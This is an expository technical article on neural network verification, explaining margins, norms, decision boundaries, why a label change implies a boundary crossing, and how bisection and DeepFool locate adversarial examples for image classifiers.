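# Why a change of label means a decision boundary in between, and how verifiers use this to find or rule out adversarial examples

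## Classifiers, perturbation balls and decision boundaries

A change too small for a person to see is often enough to make a neural network assign an image to a different class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing this. The altered images are called adversarial examples. Testing can find them but cannot show that there are none, because even a tiny neighbourhood of an image contains infinitely many other images.

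A neural network *verifier* is a program that takes a network, an input and a distance, and tries either to prove that every input within that distance gets the same label or to find one that doesn't. Many verifiers rely on the fact that, when a network's class scores are continuous, two classes must tie for the highest score somewhere on the straight line between two inputs with different labels. Using this fact requires knowing what the scores are, how distance is measured, and what the set of ties looks like.

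### Logits and the margin

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a score, called a *logit*, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label. For a greyscale image, the input numbers are the pixel brightnesses, scaled from 0 to 1. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers. Most networks end with softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one and can be read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so verifiers can leave it out.

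Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4.1, 2.6 and −0.3. Softmax turns them into about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the label is cat either way. The *margin* is the lead of the winning class over the runner-up, here 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5. More exactly, let c be the class that the network predicts at the original input. For any other input x,

g(x) = (logit of class c at x) − (highest logit among the other classes at x).

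The class c stays fixed while x varies. The label is c as long as g is positive. At g = 0 another class ties with c, and when g is negative the label has changed. *Neural Expansion* (2026) defines the margin in the same way. Some papers, including *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), measure it against the true label instead, so their margin is negative wherever the network is wrong.

The distance from an input to a change of label depends on how fast the margin can fall as the input moves, as well as on the margin itself. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes every margin ten times larger but doesn't change any input's label, so these distances stay the same.

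### Norms and balls

A *norm* measures the size of a change to the input. Most work in the field uses one of two norms. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any coordinate. If a point moves from (0.2, −0.3) to (0.5, 0.1), its coordinates change by 0.3 and 0.4, so the move has an L2 size of 0.5 and an L-infinity size of 0.4.

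The *ball* of radius ε around an input contains every input within distance ε of it. The ball is round in the L2 norm and a box with sides of length 2ε in the L-infinity norm. Linear inequalities can describe the box, as Liu, Strong and colleagues point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019). This makes it suitable for many verifiers. For images, researchers usually keep only the part of the ball where every pixel is between 0 and 1.

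The changes that a given radius allows depend on the norm. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in the L-infinity norm and 2.8 in the L2 norm. Turning a single pixel from black to white has size 1 in both. An L2 radius of 1 therefore allows the drastic change to one pixel but not the faint change to all of them, and an L-infinity radius of 0.1 does the opposite. Carlini and Wagner remark that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

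### A change of label is not the same as an error

In verification, an *adversarial example* is an input in the ball whose predicted label differs from that of the original input, regardless of the true labels. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) classify definitions by what they compare the new prediction with: the original prediction ("prediction change", the definition just given), the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance"), or the true label of the altered input ("error region"). All three agree if the network was right about the original input and the true label is the same throughout the ball, but they can differ otherwise.

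If the network already misclassifies the original input, the corrupted-instance definition counts that input as a successful attack. Carlini and Wagner, who proposed this definition, note that an attack on a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy needs no change in 20 per cent of cases. Under the prediction-change definition, an alteration that corrects the mistake counts as an adversarial example. Even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples in this sense, since true classes border on each other somewhere, and an input close to such a border has both labels in its ball. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for these reasons. The error-region definition is harder to apply because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes, true labels for the altered inputs are usually unavailable, whereas a program can compare two predictions automatically.

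The opposite failure is an altered input whose true label changes while the prediction does not. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a digit classifier with a proof that, for 87 per cent of the test images, it gives the original image's correct label everywhere in the L-infinity ball of radius 0.4. They altered images within that radius so that people would read a different digit. The classifier's labels matched the human readers' on 60 per cent of the images altered by an algorithm and 12 per cent of those altered by hand. These images were designed to make the classifier fail and are not typical of the ball, but they show that the true label can change within a radius of 0.4. A proof about the classifier's predictions cannot show this.

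### The decision boundary and the verdicts of a verifier

The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. A tie for a lower rank does not count, because if dog and fox tie for second place behind cat, a small enough step in any direction leaves the label at cat. The boundary is normally a curve when the input has two numbers, and a 783-dimensional surface when it has 784. The part that matters for a particular input is where that input's class is one of the two that tie, so the margin for that class is zero.

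An input is *locally robust* if the whole ball around it receives the same label. Its *robustness radius* is the distance from it to the nearest point of its decision boundary. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) calls this distance pointwise robustness. Papers differ on how to treat exact ties. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) counts a point on the boundary as an adversarial example, while *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) requires only that the margin never fall below zero, so it allows ties. Under either convention, a margin above zero throughout the ball proves robustness, and a point in the ball with a margin below zero disproves it.

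A verifier returns one of three verdicts: *robust* if it has proved robustness for the whole ball, *not robust* if it has found an adversarial example, and *unknown* if it has done neither. Different tools use different names for these verdicts. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual competition for verifiers, which scores a property as "holds" or "violated". The competition's query files describe the counterexample, so a proof of robustness appears there as *unsat* (no input fits the description) and an adversarial example as *sat* (some input does). A correct definite answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and unknown or a timeout scores 0.

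An "unknown" result from a verifier is not evidence against the network, though published percentages are easily misread that way. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN, which has won every competition since 2021, for up to five minutes on each of 100 images per network. At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, it proved an average of 54.3 per cent of the images robust, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was only 0.057 points, so accuracy on the original images is evidently a poor guide to robustness in the balls around them. The 54.3 per cent is only a lower limit on the share of robust images, because each remaining image may either have an adversarial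 example or have been left undecided after five minutes.

A verifier is *sound* if it never calls a non-robust input robust, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Neither property is very useful alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that picks a definite answer at random is complete. Some papers define completeness differently. Liu and colleagues also require every "violated" answer to be correct, and treat guaranteed termination as a separate property. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every robust input. As they point out, a search for adversarial examples that reports "true" whenever it finds nothing is then complete, though not sound.

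A complete verifier reaches an answer given enough time, but it may need more time than is available. Exact verification of ReLU networks, the kind described below, is NP-complete in the L-infinity norm, and the running time of every known complete method can grow exponentially with network size. When Fromherz and colleagues allowed a complete method 120 seconds per image on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 units each, it finished none of the 100 images. A complete verifier that runs out of time is as inconclusive as one that returns "unknown" for someone who has to decide about an input now.

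### ReLU units and activation regions

Complete verification is possible because common networks are built from *ReLU units*. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, t, and outputs ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The unit is on when t is positive and off when t is negative. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the input ("linear" here allows an added constant). An *activation region* is a set of inputs for which the same units are on.

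For a network with two inputs and two classes, one can picture the margin as height above a plane. This gives a continuous surface of flat facets that meet at straight creases. Each facet corresponds to an activation region, and the creases are where some unit switches. The decision boundary is where the height is zero. It runs straight across each facet it crosses and can turn only at a crease.

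In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) describe how the creases arise. Units in the first layer create straight creases that cross the whole plane. The crease of a unit in a later layer can bend, but only where it meets a crease from an earlier layer. Every activation region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Hanin and Rolnick warn against confusing these regions with *linear regions*, the largest connected areas on which the network computes a single linear function. A linear region can contain several activation regions and need not be convex, for instance when a whole layer is off and changes in the other units no longer affect the output.

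With more inputs, the boundary is still made of flat pieces, but these have more dimensions. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) states the general result that the difference between two logits is linear within one region, so the inputs where it equals zero form a flat slice of the region, fill the region, or do not exist. The difficulty is the number of regions, since one hidden layer of 60 units, with generic weights and 784 inputs, already has 2^60, about a billion billion. A flat two-dimensional cut through the input space meets far fewer. In the digit classifiers that Hanin and Rolnick trained, the number of regions on such a cut was about half the square of the number of units, or 1,800 for 60 units, and training changed it little.

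### Two small networks

Two networks, A and B, illustrate how a decision boundary is formed and are small enough to check by hand. Each has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two classes and two ReLU units, one for each input. One unit switches at x₁ = 0 and the other at x₂ = 0, so the activation regions are the four quadrants of the plane.

In network A the first class has the constant logit 1 and the second has the logit ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). The margin of the first class is

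g = 1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

The original input is (0.2, −0.3). There the first unit is on and the second is off, so g = 1 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.8 and the label is the first class.

In network B the second unit works in favour of the first class, whose logit is 1 + ReLU(x₂), against ReLU(x₁) for the second class. The margin is

g = 1 − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂).

The original input is (0.2, 0.3). Both units are on, g = 1 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the label is again the first class.

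| Region | Margin of A | Boundary of A | Margin of B | Boundary of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 (both on) | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | half-line from (1, 0), up and to the right |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 (first on) | 1 − x₁ | half-line from (1, 0) straight down | 1 − x₁ | half-line from (1, 0) straight down |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 (second on) | 1 − x₂ | half-line from (0, 1) straight left | 1 + x₂ | none |
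| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 (both off) | 1 | none | 1 | none |

The boundary of A runs up along x₁ = 1, cuts diagonally across the upper right quadrant, and then runs left along x₂ = 1. The first class is the convex region below and to the left of this boundary.

The boundary of B follows the same vertical line up to (1, 0), then slants right along the line x₁ = 1 + x₂ in the upper right quadrant. The second class occupies the wedge to the right of the boundary, and the first class's region is not convex. The boundary does not follow the slanted line below the horizontal axis. For example, the point (0.5, −0.5) is on that line, but the second unit is off there, so the margin is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and no classes tie.

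## Why a change of label forces a boundary crossing

In network A, moving in a straight line from (0.2, −0.3) to (1.2, −0.3) changes the label. The margin falls from 0.8 to −0.2, passing through zero at the boundary point (1, −0.3). The same thing happens in networks with many classes and complicated boundaries, under two conditions.

Let x be an input at which class c has a strictly higher logit than every other class, and let y be an input in the ball around x with a label other than c. Suppose that every logit is a continuous function of the input and that the ball contains the line segment from x to y. By the crossing theorem, class c then ties with another class for the highest logit at some point on this segment, and that point is no farther from x than y is.

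### The two premises

A function is continuous if a small enough change in the input changes the output by as little as one likes. Huang, Yang and colleagues observe in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that almost all networks with real-number inputs are continuous. Fully connected layers, convolutions, max pooling, softmax, ReLU, sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent are all continuous. The exceptional networks contain something like a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1, so their margin can go from positive to negative without ever being zero.

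The second premise holds for every ball around x. The points on the line are x + t(y − x), with t running from 0 to 1, and in any norm the distance from x to each point is t times the distance from x to y. So if y is in the ball, the whole line is too. The premise still holds if pixels must stay between 0 and 1, because each pixel on the line lies between its values in x and y. It also holds if the limit is on the number of pixels that may change, although that number is not a norm, because a point on the line differs from x only in the pixels where y does.

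The straight-line argument can fail for other sets of permitted changes. If the only permitted change is to rotate a digit, the straight line from the image to a rotated copy consists of blends of the two, which are not rotations, so the crossing on that line may fall outside the permitted set. The theorem still applies along the curved path that the image follows as it rotates, because the proof needs only a continuous path that stays in the permitted set.

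### Two classes

With two classes, the margin g is the logit of c minus the logit of the other class. The margin at the point x + t(y − x), written g(t), is continuous in t. It is positive at t = 0 and, unless the two logits are tied at y, negative at t = 1, so it is zero somewhere in between by the intermediate value theorem.

Increase t from 0 for as long as the margin stays positive, and let t* be the value at which this stops. By continuity, the margin at t* can't be positive, because it would then stay positive a little longer, and it can't be negative, because it would then have been negative slightly earlier. So it is zero, and t* is the first zero on the line, which is the one that matters. If y is an exact tie that the program resolved in favour of the other class, y is itself a boundary point and the theorem holds immediately.

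### Many classes and the first zero

With three or more classes, c must be compared with every other class, not only with the label of y. Suppose x is a cat and y is a fox, and the logits along the line are 1 − 2t for cat, 2t − 1 for fox and a constant 0.5 for dog. The label changes from cat to dog at t = 0.25, before the cat and fox logits are equal at t = 0.5.

| t | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin of cat | Label |
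|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | cat |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | cat and dog tie |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | dog |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | dog and fox tie |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | fox |

Cat and fox tie at t = 0.5, but dog is ahead of both there, so this tie is not on the decision boundary. The margin avoids this problem because it compares cat with whichever other class is highest. The highest of several continuous logits is also continuous, because when the input moves, it changes by no more than the logit that changes most. The margin is therefore continuous. It is positive at x and zero or negative at y, so by the two-class argument it has a first zero, here at t = 0.25. The label is c until that point, where the logit of c equals the highest of the other logits.

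The distance from x to the crossing is t* times the distance from x to y. Since t* is at most 1, the crossing is no farther than y, and it is nearer unless y is a tie. Fromherz and colleagues use this step to prove that their verifier cannot miss an adversarial example. But the crossing on a particular line need not be the nearest boundary point. In network A, the crossing at (1, −0.3) is 0.8 from the original input in both norms, while the boundary point (0.75, 0.25) is 0.55 away in the L-infinity norm and about 0.78 in the L2 norm.

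### What a ball without boundary points proves

Verifiers use the contrapositive of the theorem. If class c never ties for the top score anywhere in the ball, every input in the ball has label c, because the line segment from the center to an input with any other label would contain such a tie. A verifier can therefore search the ball for solutions of g = 0, and proving that there are none proves robustness.

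The verifier can also ignore ties that don't involve c. If dog and fox tie for the top score somewhere in the ball, with cat below them, the cat's margin is negative at that point, so the line from x to that point must already have crossed the cat's boundary.

The proof has to cover the whole boundary, though, not just the parts whose location is known. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues build test problems with known answers for verifiers. In one type of problem, the margin is a polynomial. They choose a boundary point p and place the original input at distance ε + δ from p, at right angles to the boundary, so that p lies just outside the ball of radius ε around the input. The input may still have adversarial examples, because the boundary can bend back into the ball or have a separate piece there. They therefore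 label the input robust only after a further check shows that the ball contains no boundary point, which means the margin keeps one sign throughout the ball.

### A boundary point does not guarantee another label

The converse of the theorem would be that a ball containing a boundary point also contains an adversarial example. This is false. Take a network with one input, two classes and the margin

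g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

One unit is on for positive x and the other for negative x, so g(x) is the distance of x from zero. This margin is zero at x = 0 and positive elsewhere. The ball of radius 1.5 around x = 1 runs from −0.5 to 2.5 and contains the boundary point, but the second class never scores higher than the first. Whether x = 1 counts as robust therefore depends only on how ties are treated.

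Two other cases are easy to confuse with a change of label. If the margin is ReLU(x) alone, it is zero at every x below zero, so the two classes tie on half the input space and the second class never wins. A ball can also touch an ordinary boundary without crossing it. In network A, the L-infinity ball of radius 0.55 around (0.2, −0.3) reaches the boundary only at its corner (0.75, 0.25). The margin is positive in the rest of the ball, and the inputs of the second class begin just outside it.

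A boundary point p guarantees another label nearby if p lies strictly inside the ball, exactly two classes tie for the highest score at p, and the margin has a nonzero gradient there. The gradient points in the direction in which the margin rises fastest, and its L2 length is the slope in that direction.

1. Call the two tied classes c and k. The remaining classes are behind by some positive amount at p, so by continuity they stay behind at all inputs close enough to p. Near p, the margin is simply the logit of c minus the logit of k.
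2. A step of length s against the gradient lowers the margin by s times the slope, with an error that becomes negligible compared with s as the step shrinks. The margin was zero at p, so after a short enough step it is negative and k has the highest logit.
3. Because p lies strictly inside the ball, a short enough step doesn't leave it.

At (1, −0.3) in network A, the margin's gradient is (−1, 0), and a step of 0.01 to the right gives a margin of −0.01. The resulting point, (1.01, −0.3), is an adversarial example for a ball of radius 0.85. In the one-input network above, by contrast, the margin has no gradient at x = 0 because its slope jumps there from −1 to 1.

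The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the margin x³ changes sign at x = 0 even though its gradient there is zero. At a three-way tie, the margin usually has no gradient, but it is enough if the logit of c minus the logit of one rival has a nonzero gradient. A small step against that gradient puts c behind that rival, although either of the other two classes may then have the highest logit.

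If a class is strictly ahead at some input, it stays ahead in a neighbourhood of that input. Huang and colleagues prove this by finding, for each rival, a distance within which the lead over that rival remains positive, and then taking the smallest of these distances. An adversarial example that lies inside the ball and isn't a tie therefore belongs to a set of adversarial examples with positive volume. If the lead only touches zero, the boundary may consist of a single point. Huang and colleagues use the positive volume to justify measuring robustness by the share of the ball's volume that keeps its label. The neighbourhood can be extremely small, so random sampling may still miss it.

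### Equal labels prove nothing about the points between

The theorem applies only when the labels differ. Subtract a small constant from the margin of the one-input network:

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.1.

The margin is 0.9 at both x = −1 and x = 1, so the two inputs have the same label. Between −0.1 and 0.1 the margin is negative, so inputs there have the other label. The line from −1 to 1 crosses the boundary twice, and the label changes at −0.1 and changes back at 0.1.

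Testing more points on the line doesn't solve the problem. The inputs −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 all have the same label here. For any finite list of test points that leaves out zero, we can replace 0.1 with a constant small enough that the whole gap falls between them.

In two dimensions, the same thing happens wherever the region of a class is not convex. Network B assigns both (1.5, 1) and (0.8, −1) to the first class, with margins 0.5 and 0.2. At their midpoint, (1.15, 0), the margin is −0.15, because the line between the two points cuts through the tip of the wedge that belongs to the second class.

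Equal labels at both ends of a line segment do rule out a boundary crossing in between if the margin is positive at both ends and concave, which means that its graph never dips below the straight line joining two of its points. The margin of network A is concave, since it is a constant minus two ReLU functions that only bend upwards. In an L-infinity ball, which is a box, the lowest value of a concave margin occurs at a corner, so a positive margin at every corner proves robustness. Troxell and colleagues use this fact to build another type of test problem. They let the logits depend on only some of the inputs to keep the number of corners manageable, since a box in 784 dimensions has 2^784 of them. Trained networks seldom have concave margins, so checking corners is useful for constructing test problems but rarely for verifying a real classifier.

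### The nearest tie is on the true boundary

Finding the distance to the decision boundary seems to require tracking every class at once. A point is on the part of the boundary that matters for x only if c ties with some class and no third class scores higher. With k classes, the search for a tie with a given rival must therefore also satisfy k − 2 inequalities, one for each remaining class.

Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar prove in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) that the search can leave these inequalities out. By their Proposition 2.1, if a continuous classifier scores one class c above all others at the original input, the nearest tie between c and any other class is exactly as far from that input as the decision boundary, even when ties below a higher-scoring third class are counted.

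The first-zero argument gives a direct proof. Every relevant boundary point is a tie involving c, so the nearest tie can't be farther from x than the nearest such point. For the other direction, let p be any input at which c ties with some class. Another class scores at least as high as c at p, so the margin there is zero or negative. The margin is positive at x, so it has a first zero on the line from x to p. At that point c ties for the top, and the point is no farther from x than p is. Every tie therefore has a boundary point at least as close to x, so the nearest tie and the nearest boundary point are equally far from x. If p is the nearest tie, the first zero can't be any closer, so it is p itself. Alexandr and colleagues prove the result for the L2 norm by contradiction, using the same straight line. The proof here holds in every norm because it only requires that distances grow in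 proportion along a line.

The equality holds between the smallest distances over all rivals, but it can fail for a single rival. In the example with three animals, the nearest tie on the line is between cat and dog at t = 0.25, and it is on the boundary. The tie between cat and fox at t = 0.5 is not on the boundary, and the label becomes fox only after t = 0.75. The simplified search therefore gives only a lower limit on how far an image must move before the network labels it a fox.

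Alexandr and colleagues turn the search into a system of polynomial equations. With n input numbers and k classes, dropping the inequalities reduces the system from n + k − 1 unknowns to n + 1, or from 793 to 785 for a digit classifier with ten classes. Even this small reduction matters, because the possible number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Their test of the verifier doesn't measure the effect of this reduction, because it used networks with two classes, which have no inequalities to drop.

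The simplification also works for ReLU networks. Troxell and colleagues find the robustness radius in the L-infinity norm by solving one optimisation problem for each rival class. Each solution gives the size of the smallest change to the input that makes the rival's score equal to the original class's score, with all other classes ignored. The smallest of these sizes is the robustness radius, and the input is robust at every smaller radius.

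### Why no classifier is robust at every input

No classifier that uses at least two labels can be robust at every input, however small the radius ε. If a and b are inputs with different labels, we can place a row of points along the line from a to b, including both ends, with gaps no larger than ε. If the classifier were robust at every point in the row, each point would have the same label as the next, so a and b would have the same label. The classifier therefore fails to be robust at radius ε for at least one point in the row. For two images at distance 9 and a radius of 0.1, a row of 91 points is enough.

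This proof assumes only that the classifier is defined at every point between a and b, so the logits need not be continuous. Moving from a towards b until the label first changes also gives a single input that fails at every radius, because inputs with different labels lie arbitrarily close to it.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) illustrates the result with a classifier that has one input and five training examples. The examples at 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and those at 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. A standard linear method classifies all five correctly and puts the boundary at about 0.6946. The classifier is not robust at that input for any radius, and it is robust at the training example 0.7 only for radii below about 0.0054.

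Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile and that any verdict of "robust" in the annual competition for verifiers must be wrong. The first conclusion follows only if certification means certifying the classifier at every possible input, as in a definition they quote from earlier work. The second doesn't follow, because the competition's queries concern particular inputs, and a fragile input elsewhere doesn't affect them. In their example, the input 0.4 is about 0.2946 from the boundary, so a verifier that calls it robust at radius 0.29 is correct. Their result rules out inferring from a sample of robust inputs that the classifier is robust everywhere.

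The distance between two inputs with different labels also limits how robust a classifier can be at both. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson show in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) that if both inputs are robust at radius ε, they are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would have to have both labels. The training examples 0.4 and 0.7 are 0.3 apart, so they can both be robust only at radii below 0.15. A boundary at 0.55 would have made both robust at any such radius. Training instead put the boundary almost next to 0.7, without reducing accuracy on the five examples.

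### Leaving a strip between the classes

The row of points forces a failure because every point must receive one of the ordinary labels. Leino and colleagues remove this requirement by adding an extra answer for when the classifier abstains. They call a classifier globally robust at ε if no two inputs within distance ε of each other receive different ordinary labels. A row of points from a to b can now pass through a strip where the classifier abstains, which keeps points with different ordinary labels more than ε apart.

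To decide when to abstain, they use an upper limit K on how fast each logit can change per unit of distance, known as a Lipschitz constant. Let c be the class with the highest logit. Within distance ε, the logit of c can fall by at most ε times its own limit, and the logit of a rival i can rise by at most ε times the rival's limit. The classifier gives the label c only if

logit of c > logit of i + ε (K of c + K of i)

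for every rival i. Take the logits 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and −0.3 for fox, and suppose that K is 2 for every class. At ε = 0.3 the strongest rival reaches at most 2.6 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.8, and the answer is cat. At ε = 0.5 it could reach 4.6, and the classifier abstains.

Any ordinary label that passes this test is robust at radius ε, so the classifier abstains at every input within ε of the original boundary. Running the test with ε/2 makes the classifier globally robust at ε. If two inputs at most ε apart both receive ordinary labels, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so the original network gives all three points the same label.

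A classifier could meet this definition by always abstaining, so its usefulness depends on how often it answers correctly. On MNIST, with an L2 radius of 1.58, Leino and colleagues' classifier gave a correct label with a proof of robustness for 63 per cent of images, and abstained or was wrong on the rest. In the example with five training points, a classifier with a global radius of 0.1 must abstain between about 0.645 and 0.745, a range that includes the training example at 0.7. The range is wider if the limits K are larger than necessary.

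*Playing it Safe* (2019) describes a way to abstain without Lipschitz limits. Its baseline method is meant to abstain at every input within a chosen distance of the boundary. Computing the distance to the boundary is generally infeasible for a neural network, so the method runs an attack on each new input and abstains if the attack finds a different label within the chosen distance. If the attack misses a nearby label change, the classifier answers at an input that is not robust. Lipschitz limits that are too large cause the opposite error, making the classifier abstain at robust inputs.

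A different approach leaves the classifier as it is and requires robustness only where the network is confident. Confidence here is the softmax probability of the predicted class. When two classes tie for the top, neither probability can exceed one half, so any threshold above 0.5 exempts the boundary itself. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) bases its definition of global robustness on the expectation that confidence is low near the boundary. No small change may give a confidently classified input a different label, even if the network assigns the new label with low confidence. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues found this too strict in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026). They require two nearby inputs to get the same label only if the network is confident about both, which suits a system that sends uncertain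 cases to a person.

With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a logit difference of about 2.2. If this difference changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a confident input is at least 2.2 away from the boundary, and two confident inputs with different labels are at least 4.4 apart. The stricter definition therefore holds for any radius below 2.2 and the weaker one for any radius below 4.4. Multiplying all the logits by ten divides both guaranteed distances by ten, so a confidence threshold alone doesn't guarantee a strip of any particular width. A verifier has to establish the width for each network.

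*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) computes the smallest lead a class needs over the others to guarantee that no permitted change to the input alters the label. Global questions like this are much harder than local ones because the verifier has to compare two runs of the network over all pairs of nearby inputs. Athavale and colleagues report that earlier tools for confidence-based robustness handled networks with about 15 ReLU units, while their own handles 500 units in a wide network or six layers of 50 in a deep one.

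## Locating a boundary point between two inputs and moving it closer

The crossing theorem guarantees a boundary point between two inputs with different labels but doesn't give its position. Bisection finds one by repeatedly halving the segment between the inputs, using only the predicted labels.

### Bisection

Let x be the original input, with label c, and let y be an input with another label at distance D from x. The points on the segment from x to y are again x + t(y − x), with t from 0 to 1.

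1. Set lo = 0 and hi = 1. The label is c at lo and something else at hi.
2. Run the network at the midpoint, t = (lo + hi)/2.
3. If the label there is c, move lo to the midpoint. Otherwise move hi to the midpoint.
4. If D(hi − lo) is larger than the chosen precision τ, return to step 2. Otherwise stop and report the point at hi.

The label is always c at lo and never c at hi, so by the theorem a crossing lies between them. Shrinking the interval from length D to at most τ takes log₂(D/τ) halvings, rounded up.

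In network A, the segment from (0.2, −0.3) to (1.4, 0.1) has an L2 length of 1.265. The margin is 0.8 at the start and −0.5 at the end.

| Halving | Midpoint t | Margin | Label | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | first class | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.1 | second class | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.05 | first class | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | −0.025 | second class | 0.625 to 0.6875 |
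| 5 | 0.65625 | 0.0125 | first class | 0.65625 to 0.6875 |

The interval closes in on t = 2/3, the point (1, −0.033), which is 0.843 from the original input. Reaching a precision of 0.001 takes 11 halvings, and reaching 0.000001 takes 21. Once the interval is as small as the computer's arithmetic can resolve, further halving gives no more information about the distance, although it can expose rounding errors.

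The procedure reports the point at hi because that point has a different label, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. At the exact crossing, the two labels have tied scores, and a program may return either label.

Step 3 must check whether the label is c, not whether it is the label of y. In the example with three animals, a search that moved hi only when the label was fox would end at t = 0.75, where dog and fox tie, instead of at the cat's boundary at t = 0.25.

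If the segment crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds one crossing, but not necessarily the first. Suppose the label differs from c between t = 0.1 and t = 0.2 and again after t = 0.9. The midpoint 0.5 has label c, so the search discards the first half and ends at 0.9, nine times as far from t = 0 as the first crossing. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce this risk by first testing t = 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, up to a set number of attempts. They then bisect between 0 and the smallest tested value at which the label has changed. In this example that value is 1/8, and the search finds the crossing at 0.1. If the first interval with a different label ran from 0.13 to 0.2 instead, it would lie between the test points 1/8 and 1/4, and the search would miss it.

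### Any crossing is an upper bound

The distance from the original input to the point that bisection finds is only an upper bound on the robustness radius. In network A, this distance is 0.843, while the L2 robustness radius is 0.778. The point therefore shows that a ball of radius 0.9 around the input is not robust, but it can't show this for a ball of radius 0.8, which also contains adversarial examples.

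More halvings don't help, because the error comes from the direction of the line, so finding a nearer boundary point requires a better direction. In high dimensions, a badly chosen direction leads to a boundary point much farther away than necessary. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, note that searching along a random direction gives changes orders of magnitude larger than gradient-based attacks do.

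### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, choose the direction by treating the network as if it were linear. For a linear margin g with gradient w, the nearest tie is at L2 distance g(x)/‖w‖, and the step that reaches it is

r = −g(x) w / ‖w‖².

In a real network the gradient changes as the input moves, so DeepFool recomputes it after each step and repeats until the label changes. With two classes, this is a form of Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. With several classes, DeepFool divides the lead of c over each rival by the length of that lead's gradient, and steps towards the rival with the smallest result. The steps often converge to a tie, so the method multiplies the total change by 1.02 to cross the boundary.

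At (0.2, −0.3) in network A, the margin is 0.8 and its gradient is (−1, 0). One step of length 0.8 leads to (1, −0.3), where the margin is zero, and the factor of 1.02 extends the change to 0.816. The true distance to the boundary is 0.778. The second unit is off at the original input, so the gradient doesn't account for the fact that raising x₂ above zero would also lower the margin.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest change. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, the changes it found averaged 20 per cent of the image's L2 size and took 110 milliseconds to compute. An earlier method by Szegedy and colleagues gave 25 per cent and took more than four seconds. Both figures are upper bounds on the average smallest change that alters the label, so the lower one is the better estimate of robustness, but the comparison doesn't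 show how far it is above the true value.

DeepFool can also fail to take any step. At (−0.1, −0.3) in network A, both units are off and the gradient is zero, so the formula divides by zero, although the boundary is only 0.99 away. This failure is easy to notice. It is harder to tell when DeepFool has stopped at the wrong part of the boundary, because the result is still an adversarial example, just farther from the input than necessary.

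### Flip points

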